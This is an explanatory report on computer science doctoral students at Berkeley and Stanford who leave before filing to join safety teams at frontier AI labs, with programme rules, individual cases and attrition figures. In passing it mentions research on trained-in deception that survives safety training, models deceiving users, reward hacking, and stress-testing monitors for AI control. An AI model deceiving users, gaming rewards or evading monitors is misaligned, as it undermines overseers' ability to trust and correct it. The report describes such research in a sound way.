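# Doctoral students who leave Berkeley and Stanford for safety jobs at frontier AI labs

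## What does it mean to leave a doctorate unfinished for a lab safety job?

Since 2022, some computer science doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford University have left before filing a dissertation to take full-time research jobs on safety teams at AI companies. These teams study whether their company's models behave as intended. Both campuses are within about an hour's drive of San Francisco, where two of the main employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters.

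What students give up when they leave a doctorate for one of these companies varies a good deal, and outsiders can rarely tell how much a particular student has given up. A student who entered Berkeley's programme in autumn 2022 might be working full time at a lab by summer 2025. Friends may say the student dropped out. The university may have recorded a withdrawal, with or without a master's degree first, and the student may still intend to return and file a dissertation. At Stanford, the same student could be on an approved leave with a year left to decide whether to return.

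### The jobs, and a research centre at Berkeley

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some members of their safety teams work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. They change how the company trains a model, then measure whether its behaviour changed as they wanted. Others work on interpretability, which is research on how a trained model computes its outputs. A trained model is a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so interpretability researchers record its internal activity on chosen inputs, alter parts of it and see how the answer changes. Safety teams also test models for dangerous behaviour, for instance by setting a task in which a model could deceive its user and counting how often it does.

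Much of the work on a lab safety team is designing experiments, running them and writing them up, which doctoral students in machine learning already do. A student can move to a safety team and keep the same research subject. Students also leave for the teams that build the models, for start-ups and for non-profit research groups. Those moves are outside the subject of this report, but they are useful comparisons because the university applies the same rules to all of them.

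Some of Berkeley's alignment research happens at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. CHAI's *Our People* lists ten professors. Five teach computer science or electrical engineering at Berkeley, and the others include faculty at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Ties between CHAI's faculty and the labs are not new. Pieter Abbeel, one of the Berkeley professors, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. CHAI awards no degrees, so a doctoral student who works there belongs to a university department and leaves under that department's rules.

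Pages like CHAI's are a poor source for finding people who left. One former student's entry lists a current job and "PhD Student in Artificial Intelligence (2017-2023)", so a reader can't tell whether the student finished the degree. Such pages also go out of date. CHAI's still lists a Berkeley psychology professor who "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018.

### The doctorate, step by step

American students often start a doctorate straight after a bachelor's degree, so the first years include courses that a European student would have taken for a master's. Under UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), new students in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) have two semesters to find a permanent adviser, the professor who supervises their research, and those who don't find one cannot continue. They take 24 units of graded courses, at least half in their main field. By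 the third semester they take a preliminary exam, which in computer science is a 50- to 60-minute oral with two professors. They must also teach, usually over two semesters.

The qualifying examination matters more for anyone thinking of leaving. The student prepares a talk of about 45 minutes on a research area or a dissertation plan, and four examiners interrupt with questions. They judge whether the student can in all likelihood produce an acceptable dissertation, so the work can be far from finished. Berkeley says that only 6 percent of its students, across all subjects, have failed their first attempt since 1975.

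A student who passes the qualifying exam advances to candidacy and has little left to complete except the dissertation. The dissertation needs a committee of at least three professors, and the student gives a one-hour talk on its main results. To graduate, the student must file the dissertation, which means submitting the final text to the university. A student who leaves without filing does not receive the doctorate.

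Stanford's computer science students meet much the same requirements in a different order, according to the university's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science*. First-year students rotate through up to three professors' research groups before choosing one. The deadlines compare as follows.

| Step | UC Berkeley, EECS | Stanford University, computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent adviser | End of second semester | End of first year |
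| Early hurdle | Preliminary oral by third semester | Three foundation or breadth courses by end of second year |
| Candidacy | After the qualifying examination | End of second year |
| Qualifying examination | Within six semesters, though computer science students usually take it by the end of fourth year | End of third year |
| Dissertation proposal | Often part of the qualifying examination, otherwise by end of tenth semester | Spring of fourth year |
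| Expected length | 11 semesters | Six years |

The difference in the candidacy row can mislead anyone reading CVs. A "PhD candidate" at Berkeley has passed the qualifying examination, which is the usual American meaning of the term. At Stanford, the term can describe a second-year student who has not yet taken the examination, because candidacy there depends on courses and on having an adviser. Stanford candidacy also starts a five-year limit for finishing everything else.

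A student who entered Berkeley in autumn 2022 completes eleven semesters in December 2027. UC Berkeley's *About the Program*, in the guide for that entry year, allowed slightly more time, 5.5 to 6 years. By the summer of 2025, the student has finished six semesters, the preliminary examination and probably the courses, and has either just taken the qualifying examination or still has to take it. The remaining work is mostly research, and the lab is also offering to pay the student to do research.

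Berkeley covers tuition and fees for its doctoral students in EECS and gives them a stipend or salary for as long as they make good progress. In the first year the money comes from fellowships, research appointments or both. After that it usually comes from a research appointment, and the department tells students to ask their adviser first for help with money. At Stanford, according to the frequently asked questions on the university's *PhD* pages, the host professor and the department each pay half of a half-time research assistantship during first-year rotations. Once a student settles with an adviser, the adviser pays all of it. Fellowships alter these arrangements at both universities, but from the second year on most students depend on one professor's budget.

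### Withdrawal, with or without a master's degree

The simplest way to leave is to withdraw. Berkeley requires students to register continuously until they finish, and a student who withdraws can't attend again until the department readmits them. Readmission "is not guaranteed", according to the handbook. Applicants explain what has changed since they last enrolled and how they plan to support themselves. They also submit a letter from an EECS professor who agrees to advise them and promises academic, research and financial support, which in practice means finding a professor with room in the group and enough funding.

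It is less clear how long students have to return this way. The EECS handbook sets no final date, though it asks returning students to justify courses more than seven years old unless the department already has an approved study plan on file. UC Berkeley's *Campus Policies*, a page for students in the Master of Engineering programme, describes a campus-wide window of five years in which former graduate students can re-enrol in their old programme without applying again, though they still need the letter.

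Stanford has no fixed window either. Under the university's *5.4.1 Program Discontinuation and Reinstatement*, a student who has withdrawn must apply for reinstatement and pay a fee, and the degree programme decides. It may consider how long the student was away, what they did in that time, how likely they are to finish and whether it can support them financially. A few years of published research at a lab might well help with some of these, but the programme does not have to approve the application. If the student's candidacy has expired, the programme must extend it before reinstating the student.

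Outsiders see no sign of a plain withdrawal except that the student starts a job and no degree appears. Berkeley requires every departing student to fill in an exit survey, but the department's leaders receive only anonymous totals.

Many students who withdraw can leave with a master's degree if they arrange it beforehand. Berkeley requires 24 units of coursework, including some research units, and either a thesis or a project report. Courses for the master's can also count towards the doctorate, so a third-year student may have little left to do except write the report. The student must be registered in the semester of submission or pay a reduced fee that Berkeley charges people who have only a thesis or report left to submit.

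Stanford's timing for awarding a master's degree is tighter. According to Stanford University's *PhD* page on master's degree petitions, students who don't already have a master's may apply for one once they reach candidacy, but they receive it only after passing the qualifying examination and completing 45 units. Someone who leaves after two years, before taking that examination, would usually not receive the degree.

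The master's improves the CV but doesn't affect the right to return. It also doesn't show that a student has left, because many Berkeley doctoral students receive the degree along the way and continue. Someone with a master's dated 2024 may have left that summer or may still be working on the doctorate.

### Leave, and leave that runs out

A leave of absence keeps a student's place open. Stanford University's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Graduate Students* allows up to a year away, with the department's approval, and an extension of up to one more year. Total leave cannot exceed two years, including summers. A student who comes back in time does not have to be reinstated or pay the reinstatement fee.

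Students on leave cannot meet any degree requirement, so they cannot use a free week to take the qualifying examination or defend a dissertation. The time limit on candidacy keeps running, except during parental and military leave. Suppose a Stanford student who began in autumn 2022 reaches candidacy in June 2024 and takes the full two years of leave from autumn 2025. The five-year limit falls in June 2029, less than two years after the student returns. Stanford University's *5.3.1 Leaves of Absence*, an older statement of the policy, restricts assistantships and most fellowships to enrolled students, so students on leave lose that pay. International students need a further approval, and visa rules narrow their choices.

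Berkeley's EECS handbook lists no ordinary leave of this kind. A student who will miss a term withdraws and hopes to be readmitted. Students doing degree-related research outside California can register *in absentia* for up to four semesters, at 15 percent of the usual tuition and student services fees, but a job in San Francisco would not qualify. A former Berkeley student who describes themselves as "on leave" may well have formally withdrawn.

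A leave of absence is also the hardest kind of exit to detect. According to Stanford University's *Leaves of Absence*, students on leave keep their university email account and access to online systems, but lose access to libraries and offices. A Stanford email address on a paper therefore does not show that its author is still enrolled.

If the student neither returns nor extends the leave, Stanford's registrar closes the degree programme that term. The student can petition to reverse this within the same term. After that, the student can return only through reinstatement, on the same terms as someone who withdrew on purpose. A person can therefore go from "on leave" to "left" by missing a deadline, without changing jobs and possibly without having decided to leave. A personal website that still says "on leave" three years later is probably out of date, since Stanford makes few exceptions.

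### Filing while employed

Some people take the job and still finish the degree. This report counts them as leavers because it defines a leaver as anyone who starts full-time work before filing their dissertation. This route suits students who have nearly finished the work for their doctorate. The departments do not design their programmes around it. Berkeley warns entering students that most advisers expect them to progress at a rate that leaves little time for a job in industry.

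At Berkeley, a doctoral candidate who only has to file the dissertation can pay half the registration fee for one final semester. Students can use this option once, and only immediately after a semester of normal registration, so it suits someone who starts the job in June and files by December. A student who has been unregistered for longer can instead enrol in a single research unit under their adviser over the summer and file then. For a lab employee with a finished draft and a willing adviser, this is much easier than being readmitted for a full semester.

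Stanford requires students to register in any term in which they defend or submit. Stanford University's *Special Registration Statuses for Graduate Students* sets a $150 fee for a "graduation quarter", which is for students who have only the defence or the submission left and can again be used once per degree. Reinstated students can use it, so even someone who withdrew years earlier could in principle return for one quarter and graduate. The programme would have to agree to reinstate them, and to grant a new term of candidacy if the old one had expired. Students who still have writing to do can stay enrolled at a reduced rate once they have finished their courses and other requirements.

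Only this last exit produces a doctorate, and at Berkeley it leaves a dated public record. EECS includes each dissertation and master's thesis in its numbered series of online technical reports, so anyone can compare the filing date with the start of a job. A report in the series shows that the student filed, but a missing report does not prove that the student never did, because authors may ask for a later publication date.

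## Which students have left, and what happened to them?

Three Berkeley students since 2022 fit the pattern closely enough to describe in detail. Collin Burns went to OpenAI, Johannes Treutlein to Anthropic and Erik Jenner to Google DeepMind, apparently years before Berkeley students normally finish. It is unclear from their public profiles whether any of them has since filed a dissertation. A few other Berkeley students nearly meet the definition of a leaver. Stanford has no equally well-documented case from the same years.

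### Four students who started in 2022

CHAI (2022) announced on 10 August that four new doctoral students would start at Berkeley that autumn. Stuart Russell was to advise Jenner, Treutlein and Shreyas Kapur, and Pieter Abbeel was to advise Jakub Grudzien (now Jakub Grudzien Kuba).

Their stated interests differed from the start. Jenner wanted to develop ways of aligning AI with human values that could still work for very powerful systems. Treutlein wanted AI systems to remain safe and reliable as they became more capable. Kapur was interested in algorithms that learn about the world as quickly and robustly as people do, and Kuba in the basic principles of intelligence. By the end of February 2025, Jenner and Treutlein, the two with safety interests, were working on lab safety teams, while Kapur and Kuba appear to have stayed at Berkeley. Four people are too few to estimate a rate, but the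 split is what one would expect, since safety teams hire people who do safety research.

CHAI's list of people doesn't show these moves, so the evidence for each comes from other sources. In September 2026 the list still gave all four as students from "Fall 2022 - Present", and Treutlein's biography still described him as a first-year student.

### Erik Jenner

Before enrolling at Berkeley, Jenner interned at CHAI as a master's student in Amsterdam. He worked on making reward functions, the scores that systems learn to maximise, easier to interpret. He arrived at Berkeley with two fellowships. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, lists him in its fellowship class of 2022 in the profile *Erik Jenner*, which also lists him as an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow. Open Philanthropy is a large funder of AI safety research.

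Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. He had completed five of the expected eleven semesters of his doctorate. Jenner has also been a mentor for MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. His new team, AGI Safety & Alignment, is DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Rohin Shah, a CHAI doctoral student from 2014 to 2020, also works on technical AGI safety at DeepMind.

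His research stayed on a similar subject when he moved from Berkeley to DeepMind. At Berkeley, one of his projects stress-tested white-box monitors, which check a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. At DeepMind he has worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, where the monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. His broader focus is AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm a model could do even if its developers have failed to align it.

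In a short staff profile, MATS calls him "previously" a PhD student and mentions no doctorate. MATS doesn't say how he left or whether he still plans to file his dissertation, but it had no particular reason to in such a profile, so it's probably a mistake to read more into the wording.

### Johannes Treutlein

Treutlein joined Anthropic in 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, which doesn't give a month, so he had completed between three and five semesters at Berkeley by then. Like Jenner, he had started with support from both funders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein*. At the time, he planned to study learned optimisation, in which a trained model itself comes to pursue some goal, and how to ensure that a model's goals hold up in unfamiliar situations.

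Treutlein began working with Evan Hubinger, who started the team he later joined, before his doctorate. In summer 2022 Treutlein was one of 31 participants in MATS's first full-scale programme, which ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, was his mentor. They wrote a paper on the risks of using AI models as predictors, and Treutlein had enrolled at Berkeley by the time he published a follow-up at a 2023 conference. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and started the Alignment Stress-Testing team, where Treutlein now works.

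Treutlein has called the programme a "matchmaker" between Hubinger and himself. He was talking about joint research projects, so the remark doesn't explain why he took the job. But he had worked with Hubinger, his future team leader, before he became Russell's student, which makes it less plausible that the lab simply found a promising student in Russell's group and hired him away.

The team looks for ways Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail, and tries to demonstrate those failures by experiment. Hubinger calls this red-teaming in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The team's first large project was the "Sleeper Agents" paper, which showed that deceptive behaviour trained into a model could survive later safety training. Treutlein was not there at the start, since Hubinger named two other people as the team's members when he announced it. In a later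 talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger pointed out "Johannes" among the team members in the room. He also described a requirement for internal review in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

As with Jenner, MATS mentions the start of a doctorate and not the end of one.

### The two who stayed

Kuba described himself as a fourth-year doctoral student on his personal site, *Jakub Grudzien Kuba*, in May 2026, as expected for a student who entered in autumn 2022. Sergey Levine now advises him alongside Abbeel. His Berkeley research uses machine learning to optimise designs from existing data, and could be applied to proteins, drugs and computer chips.

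He also interned at Squarepoint Capital, a quantitative investment firm, in summer 2024, and he is a student researcher at Meta, where he works on training AI agents when data is scarce. Neither position counts as leaving, because he held both while enrolled and neither was on a safety team at a frontier lab.

The evidence on Kapur is a little weaker. On his personal site, *Shreyas Kapur*, he still described himself in early 2026 as Russell's student, back from a summer with the planning team at Waymo, the self-driving car company. But he gave no year of study, and personal sites can go long out of date. His most recent listed paper is from 2025. Nothing suggests that he has left, and CHAI's list still includes him, but it also includes Jenner and Treutlein, who are no longer there.

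All four members of the class have worked for companies in some form. Kuba and Kapur did so through internships and part-time research posts, which let them keep their places.

### Collin Burns

Burns entered Berkeley earlier, probably in 2021. In *Collin Burns on Alignment Research and Discovering Latent Knowledge*, an interview about his 2023 conference paper, the interviewer introduces him as a second-year student of Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein. He had already written two widely used tests of language models with Steinhardt and others. The 2023 paper describes an attempt to find out from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true, without training on human judgements.

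Developers at the time relied heavily on people to rate a model's answers. Burns said in the interview that he thought this would stop working once models could do things that people were unable to check, so he wanted to study the problem without human judgements, under conditions that resembled those of future systems.

At OpenAI he worked on much the same problem. His website, *Collin Burns*, first lists a paper on how much of a strong model's ability developers can draw out with supervision from something weaker. Burns was one of the paper's main contributors. His co-authors included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, set up to work on controlling AI more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, so Burns must have started at OpenAI before then.

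Burns left OpenAI after less than two years. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named him among the safety researchers who had left in the months after Sutskever and Leike did. Goldman's main source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offered an explanation for the departures but could not speak to everyone's reasons. Goldman did not report a reason from Burns himself.

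Burns then worked at Anthropic, and in April 2026 he briefly had a government job. The Commerce Department chose him to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI models for the US government. Accounts of what followed differ slightly. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The newspaper's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

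An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. By all accounts, he lost the post within days. The explanation for his removal comes from anonymous sources, though the timing makes it believable. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

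It is hard to tell whether Burns has a doctorate. His site lists four papers and a former world record for solving a Rubik's Cube, but no employer or degree. The bibliography site csauthors.net, in *Collin Burns*, lists at least 13 papers by him between 2019 and 2026. It lists no thesis from 2023 onwards, but that is only weak evidence that he has no doctorate, because such databases often miss theses.

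If Burns entered in 2021, he had completed at most five semesters when he started at OpenAI. Very few people finish a Berkeley doctorate that quickly, so he almost certainly took the job before filing his dissertation and counts as a leaver.

### Near cases on CHAI's list

CHAI's alumni include other former doctoral students at frontier labs, some of whom may also have left their programs early. Sam Toyer is the closest match. CHAI's *Sam Toyer* lists him as Russell's student from 2018 to 2024 and now a member of OpenAI's model safety team. But six years is slightly longer than Berkeley expects a doctorate to take, which makes an early exit less likely, and he may have finished before finding a job. CHAI doesn't say whether he completed a dissertation, so counting him as a leaver would be a guess.

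Olivia Watkins, a student of Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, was at Berkeley from autumn 2019 to spring 2024 and then went to OpenAI. That is ten semesters, one short of the expected length. CHAI lists her as a "Member of Technical Staff" but doesn't name her team. OpenAI uses that title widely, so it doesn't show whether she works on safety. It is also unclear whether Michael Dennis, a student from 2016 to 2023, works on safety at Google DeepMind.

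Lawrence Chan is hard to classify. He has worked since January 2023 at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CHAI lists him among its alumni and, in the same entry, as still pursuing a doctorate under Anca Dragan and Russell. If the entry is right, he took the job without giving up the degree. Either way, his move falls outside the pattern because METR is not a frontier lab.

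Scott Emmons finished his doctorate under Russell and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He and Jenner co-wrote a 2024 paper with Kapur and Russell on whether a chess-playing neural network looks ahead at future moves. Jenner left for DeepMind after five semesters, and Kapur apparently stayed. The three students had the same adviser and overlapping research, so neither factor can explain their different outcomes.

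### Stanford

The clearest Stanford example is Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a machine learning doctorate there before 2022 and applied to OpenAI. He got the job after six weeks of interview preparation, whereas the doctorate might have taken him six years. Ziegler thought many other people could do the same. Catherine Olsson, another early example, started a doctorate at New York University on computational models of human vision, then decided to work directly on AI safety. She went to OpenAI, and later to Google Brain and Anthropic.

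Students who have gone from an unfinished Stanford doctorate to a frontier lab's safety team since 2022 are hard to find, and none has a public record comparable to Jenner's or Treutlein's. There may be few such students. They may also be less visible, since some could still be on leave, and Berkeley students at CHAI are unusually easy to follow because the centre has announced new students by name.

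Some Stanford students have taken other routes. Alex Tamkin completed a computer science doctorate there under Noah Goodman and is now a research scientist at Anthropic, according to *Alex Tamkin*, a profile by the research non-profit FAR.AI. He has worked on understanding and controlling large language models. In one project, he and his colleagues altered a neural network so that each layer had to express its activity as a set of codes that are either on or off, which people can inspect more easily than long lists of numbers. Lab safety teams also do this kind of interpretability research.

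Nathan Hu went in the opposite direction, from a lab to a doctorate. Hu's gap year, described in *Nathan Hu*, began with a research residency at Anthropic under Hubinger and continued with a MATS project under Lee Sharkey. Hu then started a doctorate at Stanford on the interpretability of language models. The work at Anthropic concerned reward hacking, which is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. It led to a 2025 paper on which Hu's co-authors included Treutlein, who had left a doctoral programme for the lab.

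A residency is temporary, so Hu did not necessarily turn down a permanent job at Anthropic to study. Still, after working on a safety team, Hu started a doctorate in a closely related subject.

### How a finished degree can look like an early exit

Trenton Bricken was a doctoral student at Harvard, not Berkeley or Stanford, but his case is a reason not to read too much into any of these profiles. The Pehlevan Group, a Harvard research group where he spent a short trial period, has an entry titled *Trenton Bricken* that lists him as a rotation student who went on to the Kreiman Lab and then Anthropic. The entry mentions no degree, so it looks very much like the record of someone who left early.

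Yet Bricken has a doctorate. In his own account, on the MATS page *Trenton Bricken*, it is a PhD in systems biology with a thesis titled "Sparse Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks". He now works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is trying to get the company's model, Claude, to find signs of misalignment automatically. Neither profile gives the date of his thesis or of his arrival at Anthropic. He may have filed the thesis before he took the job, or he may have left his program for the job and filed while working there.

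Jenner, Treutlein or Burns could have done the same without its showing in their public profiles.

### What the three have in common

| | Collin Burns | Johannes Treutlein | Erik Jenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered Berkeley | Probably 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Advisers | Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein | Stuart Russell | Stuart Russell |
| Semesters completed before the job | 3 to 5, if he entered in 2021 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
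| First safety job | OpenAI, by May 2024 | Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
| Later moves | Anthropic, then briefly CAISI | None announced | None announced |
| Doctorate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

All three left before the middle of the programme, probably with most of their dissertation research still to do. If any of them files a dissertation, he will probably have to write much of it while employed, or persuade Berkeley and an adviser to count research from the lab towards it.

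They had also chosen their subject before they left. Treutlein and Jenner had worked on AI safety before the doctorate, and Burns was publishing on the honesty of language models by his second year. Outside funding is less useful for explaining who left. Treutlein and Jenner held the same two fellowships, which would have made them less dependent on Russell's budget, but Tamkin was also an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow and he finished his doctorate.

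These three may not be typical of the people who leave. Jenner and Treutlein have public profiles partly because they took part in a mentoring programme that publicises where its participants go next, and journalists wrote about Burns because he left OpenAI during a wave of resignations and later lost a government post. A student who joined a safety team, published little and never updated a website would be very hard to find, as would one who spent a year at a lab and returned to Berkeley without announcing it.

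## How common are these departures?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the doctoral students who leave Berkeley or Stanford for lab safety teams. The three Berkeley cases since 2022 are a minimum. The number of students with similar interests is also unknown, so the rate of departure can't be calculated.

A proper count would start with everyone who entered a programme in a particular year and check later how many had finished. According to the National Research Council's *The Path to the Ph.D* (1996), this is the most accurate way to measure attrition, the share of an entering class that never receives the degree. Searching the labs' staff pages would turn up some names but wouldn't show how many similar students had stayed at university.

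Anyone counting these departures would have to decide whether a Stanford student who works at Anthropic on an approved leave has left. They would also have to wait, since students who entered in autumn 2022 are not due to finish until 2027 or 2028. And they would need a comparison group. The best one would probably be machine learning students who entered the same department in the same year but don't work on safety, because companies recruit them too.

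### How many students normally finish

Many students left computing doctorates long before AI labs had safety teams. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) reports Council of Graduate Schools data on students who started in the 1990s in 17 computing programmes at 15 institutions. After ten years, 41.5 percent had a doctorate and 51.4 percent had left, about half of them in the first two years. Engineering programmes lost 26.7 percent over ten years.

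The dot-com boom fell within that period, and the association suggested that it may have drawn computing students away, but it had no comparable figures for students who started after the crash. The University of California Office of the President's *Doctoral Persistence and Completion Rates* (2014) puts ten-year completion in Berkeley engineering and computer science at 54 percent for students who entered in 1992–94, 64 percent for 1996–98 and 71 percent for 2000–02. The increase fits the dot-com explanation, but completion across all Berkeley subjects also rose, so the boom can't fully explain it.

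| Students | Year of entry | Doctorate within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 17 US programmes | 1990s | 41.5% |
| Engineering and computer science, Berkeley | 2000–02 | 70.7% |
| Engineering and computer science, all University of California campuses | 2007–09 | About 70% |
| All subjects, all University of California campuses | 2013–15 | 75% |

The third row comes from the University of California's *Graduate Academic and Graduate Professional Students* and the last from its *Accountability Report 2026*. In the 2013–15 classes, completion rates ranged from 65 to 86 percent across disciplines. The *Accountability Report 2025* still placed engineering and computer science among the fields with lower completion rates.

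For Berkeley, a reasonable but rough baseline is that about three in ten engineering and computer science students do not finish within ten years. This figure pools computer science with the rest of engineering and covers every reason for leaving, including illness, failed exams and jobs unrelated to AI. It is also an average across groups that differ widely, since 81 percent of Berkeley's international students in these fields finished, compared with about 64 percent of the American ones.

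Most doctoral students who don't finish leave early. Across the University of California, 27 percent of those who entered engineering and computer science programs in 2000–02 had left by the end of their fourth year, and 34 percent had no doctorate after ten years. About 18 percent of entrants stopped at a master's degree. Jenner and Treutlein left Berkeley within five semesters, when departures are fairly common.

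Of the 1,154 students in these fields who reached candidacy by their fourth year, all but 46 finished within ten years. Of those who had not reached it by then, only 48 percent finished. A department would therefore notice fairly quickly, even without a comparison group, if more than a few students in candidacy began leaving for lab safety teams. Departures in the second or third year are much harder to distinguish from the usual attrition.

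Stanford's figures look better, but they may understate eventual departures. Wally Boston's *PhD Completion Rates* quotes the university's dashboard for all doctoral subjects, which shows that 63.2 percent of students graduate within six years and that the worst recent entering class, 2018–19, had 13.4 percent non-completers. That class had had far less than ten years to drop out. Stanford's *Doctoral Completion & Time-to-degree* also counts a student on approved leave as "current", and one who leaves without a degree or switches to a master's as "discontinued". Someone who took a lab job on a two-year leave would therefore not appear as a loss until the leave ran out.

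The length of the follow-up period alone can change the estimated departure rate. In the Council of Graduate Schools' results for all subjects together, 36 percent of students had finished after six years and 57 percent after ten (Sowell, 2008). Counting everyone without a degree at year six as a departure would have misclassified more than a third of the students who finished within ten years.

The most recent national source, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, collects data from computing departments in the United States and Canada on new students, enrolment, degrees and graduates' first jobs, but gives no completion or attrition rate. A rate can't be reliably calculated by dividing degrees by entrants, because students who graduate in the same year entered in different years, and class sizes changed between those years. The 63 departments with complete records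 awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, and had admitted about 1,230 students in 2020 and 1,714 in 2021. The completion rate would be 110 percent based on the 2020 entrants and 79 percent based on the 2021 entrants.

### What two out of four can show

Two of the four students in CHAI's 2022 class left for lab safety teams, but a class of four is too small to show what share of CHAI's students leave overall.

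Suppose each of the four had the same chance, *p*, of leaving, and that each decided independently. The standard exact method for a 95 percent interval looks for the lowest *p* at which two or more departures would still happen 2.5 percent of the time. The chances of exactly two, three and four departures add up to

6*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025

and the solution is about 0.07. By symmetry the upper limit is 0.93. The class is therefore compatible with a departure rate of anything from about 7 to 93 percent.

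Even that interval has too high a lower limit, because it assumes the class was picked at random. The class is of interest because it contains known leavers. If a class only attracts attention when at least one member has left, the probabilities in the equation must be divided by the probability of at least one departure. This reduces the lower limit to about 2 percent and barely changes the upper limit.

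A made-up example shows how the selection works. Twenty research groups each admit four students, and the true departure rate is 10 percent. The chance that a particular group loses two or more students is only about 5 percent. But the chance that at least one of the twenty does is about two in three, and people will talk about that group.

Ordinary attrition could produce the same result. If three in ten students never finish, as at Berkeley, about a third of four-person classes would lose at least two. The comparison isn't exact, since Jenner and Treutlein left early and either may still file a dissertation. Still, a department could not conclude from two departures in a class of four alone that anything had changed.

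The students also were not equally likely to join a safety team. Only Jenner and Treutlein had announced an interest in safety when they arrived, so one could just as well count two out of two. Counting every computer science student who entered Berkeley that autumn would give a far smaller percentage from the same two departures. The two-out-of-two count is probably closest to what people want to know, which is how often students who already work on safety leave for a lab, but with only two people, its interval runs from 16 to 100 percent.

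### Who is missing from the records

Some errors in an informal count make departures look more common than they are. A student who joins a well-known team and publishes there is easy to find, and friends and journalists will mention the move. Few people write about a fifth-year student who is still at Berkeley. Asking around will therefore turn up most of the prominent leavers and only a few of the students who stayed.

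Other errors make the count too low. Students on leave still look like students, and people who left often drop the unfinished degree from their profiles. As the Computing Research Association pointed out in 2014, even a department doesn't know, when a student goes on leave, whether they will return, and statisticians struggle to find people who have left.

The number of students known to have left for prominent teams may be nearly right, but the rate people infer from it is probably too high. Students who joined a lab quietly, or went back to their doctorate after a year, are likely to be undercounted. It isn't clear which of these errors is larger.

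Better data on graduates will not show how common these departures are. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) uses a near-census of American science and engineering doctorates from 2019 to May 2026, about 226,000 people, and matches graduates to LinkedIn profiles to see where they went to work. It reports AI-written text in 29 percent of the dissertations from 2026 and none before 2023. Graduates with AI text in their dissertations were more likely to enter industry than others from the same programme and year.

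Gross and colleagues have job histories for nearly every recent doctoral graduate, which is close to the data needed to count students who left. But they built their sample from filed dissertations, so it omits students who never file. Burns, Treutlein and Jenner would each be included only if they had filed by May 2026. A student who left for a job and filed while working there would look the same in the data as any other graduate working in industry.

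The same limit applies to the Taulbee figures on first jobs. Among the American graduates in 2025 whose departments knew their employment status, 61.7 percent went to industry. Departments did not know the status of 578 of the 2,093 graduates, even though these students had finished their degrees.

Researchers could count these departures by applying the LinkedIn matching to entering students. The University of California calculates completion rates from enrolment and degree records for every doctoral student, and Stanford has similar records. Researchers with access to these records could look up where each student who entered in 2022 was working three years later, though separating safety teams from other employers would probably require checking by hand. The National Academies have considered what further data might be needed to follow trends in computing doctorates, but no such count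 seems to exist yet.

### More leavers, or bigger teams?

Students, including Ziegler at Stanford, were already leaving doctorates for AI labs before 2022. The number who go to safety teams has probably risen since then, mainly because there are many more safety jobs. The Anthropic team that Treutlein joined, for example, did not exist in summer 2022.

Figures for the growth of the labs' safety teams are poor. The best-known count comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who in March 2026 compared safety staff with total staff at several AI companies. According to Mentat, a website that discussed her column, she counted 373 safety staff at four labs, or 3.4 percent of their employees, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. Mentat also notes that the count does not define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy and the moderation of users' behaviour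 are different jobs. Many of the 373 may have jobs that a doctoral student in interpretability would not apply for.

Teams also change their names and disappear. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Members of a disbanded team may continue the same research elsewhere in the company, so counting staff by team name could show a drop that never happened. Olson's count covers a single date, and calculating a growth rate for the labs would require a similar count from 2022.

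Estimates for the whole field go back further. One from 2022 put it at about 400 people, including those who work on policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 1,100, of whom 600 do technical work. That total includes people at universities and non-profits, so it doesn't measure lab hiring. The analysis lists staff by organisation, including 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, both of which test models. Its author explained in the comments that the number of safety staff at some organisations was a guess, and one reader thought the total much too low. The rise since 2022 is large enough that the field would still have grown if the estimates were off by a good deal, but the exact figures aren't reliable.

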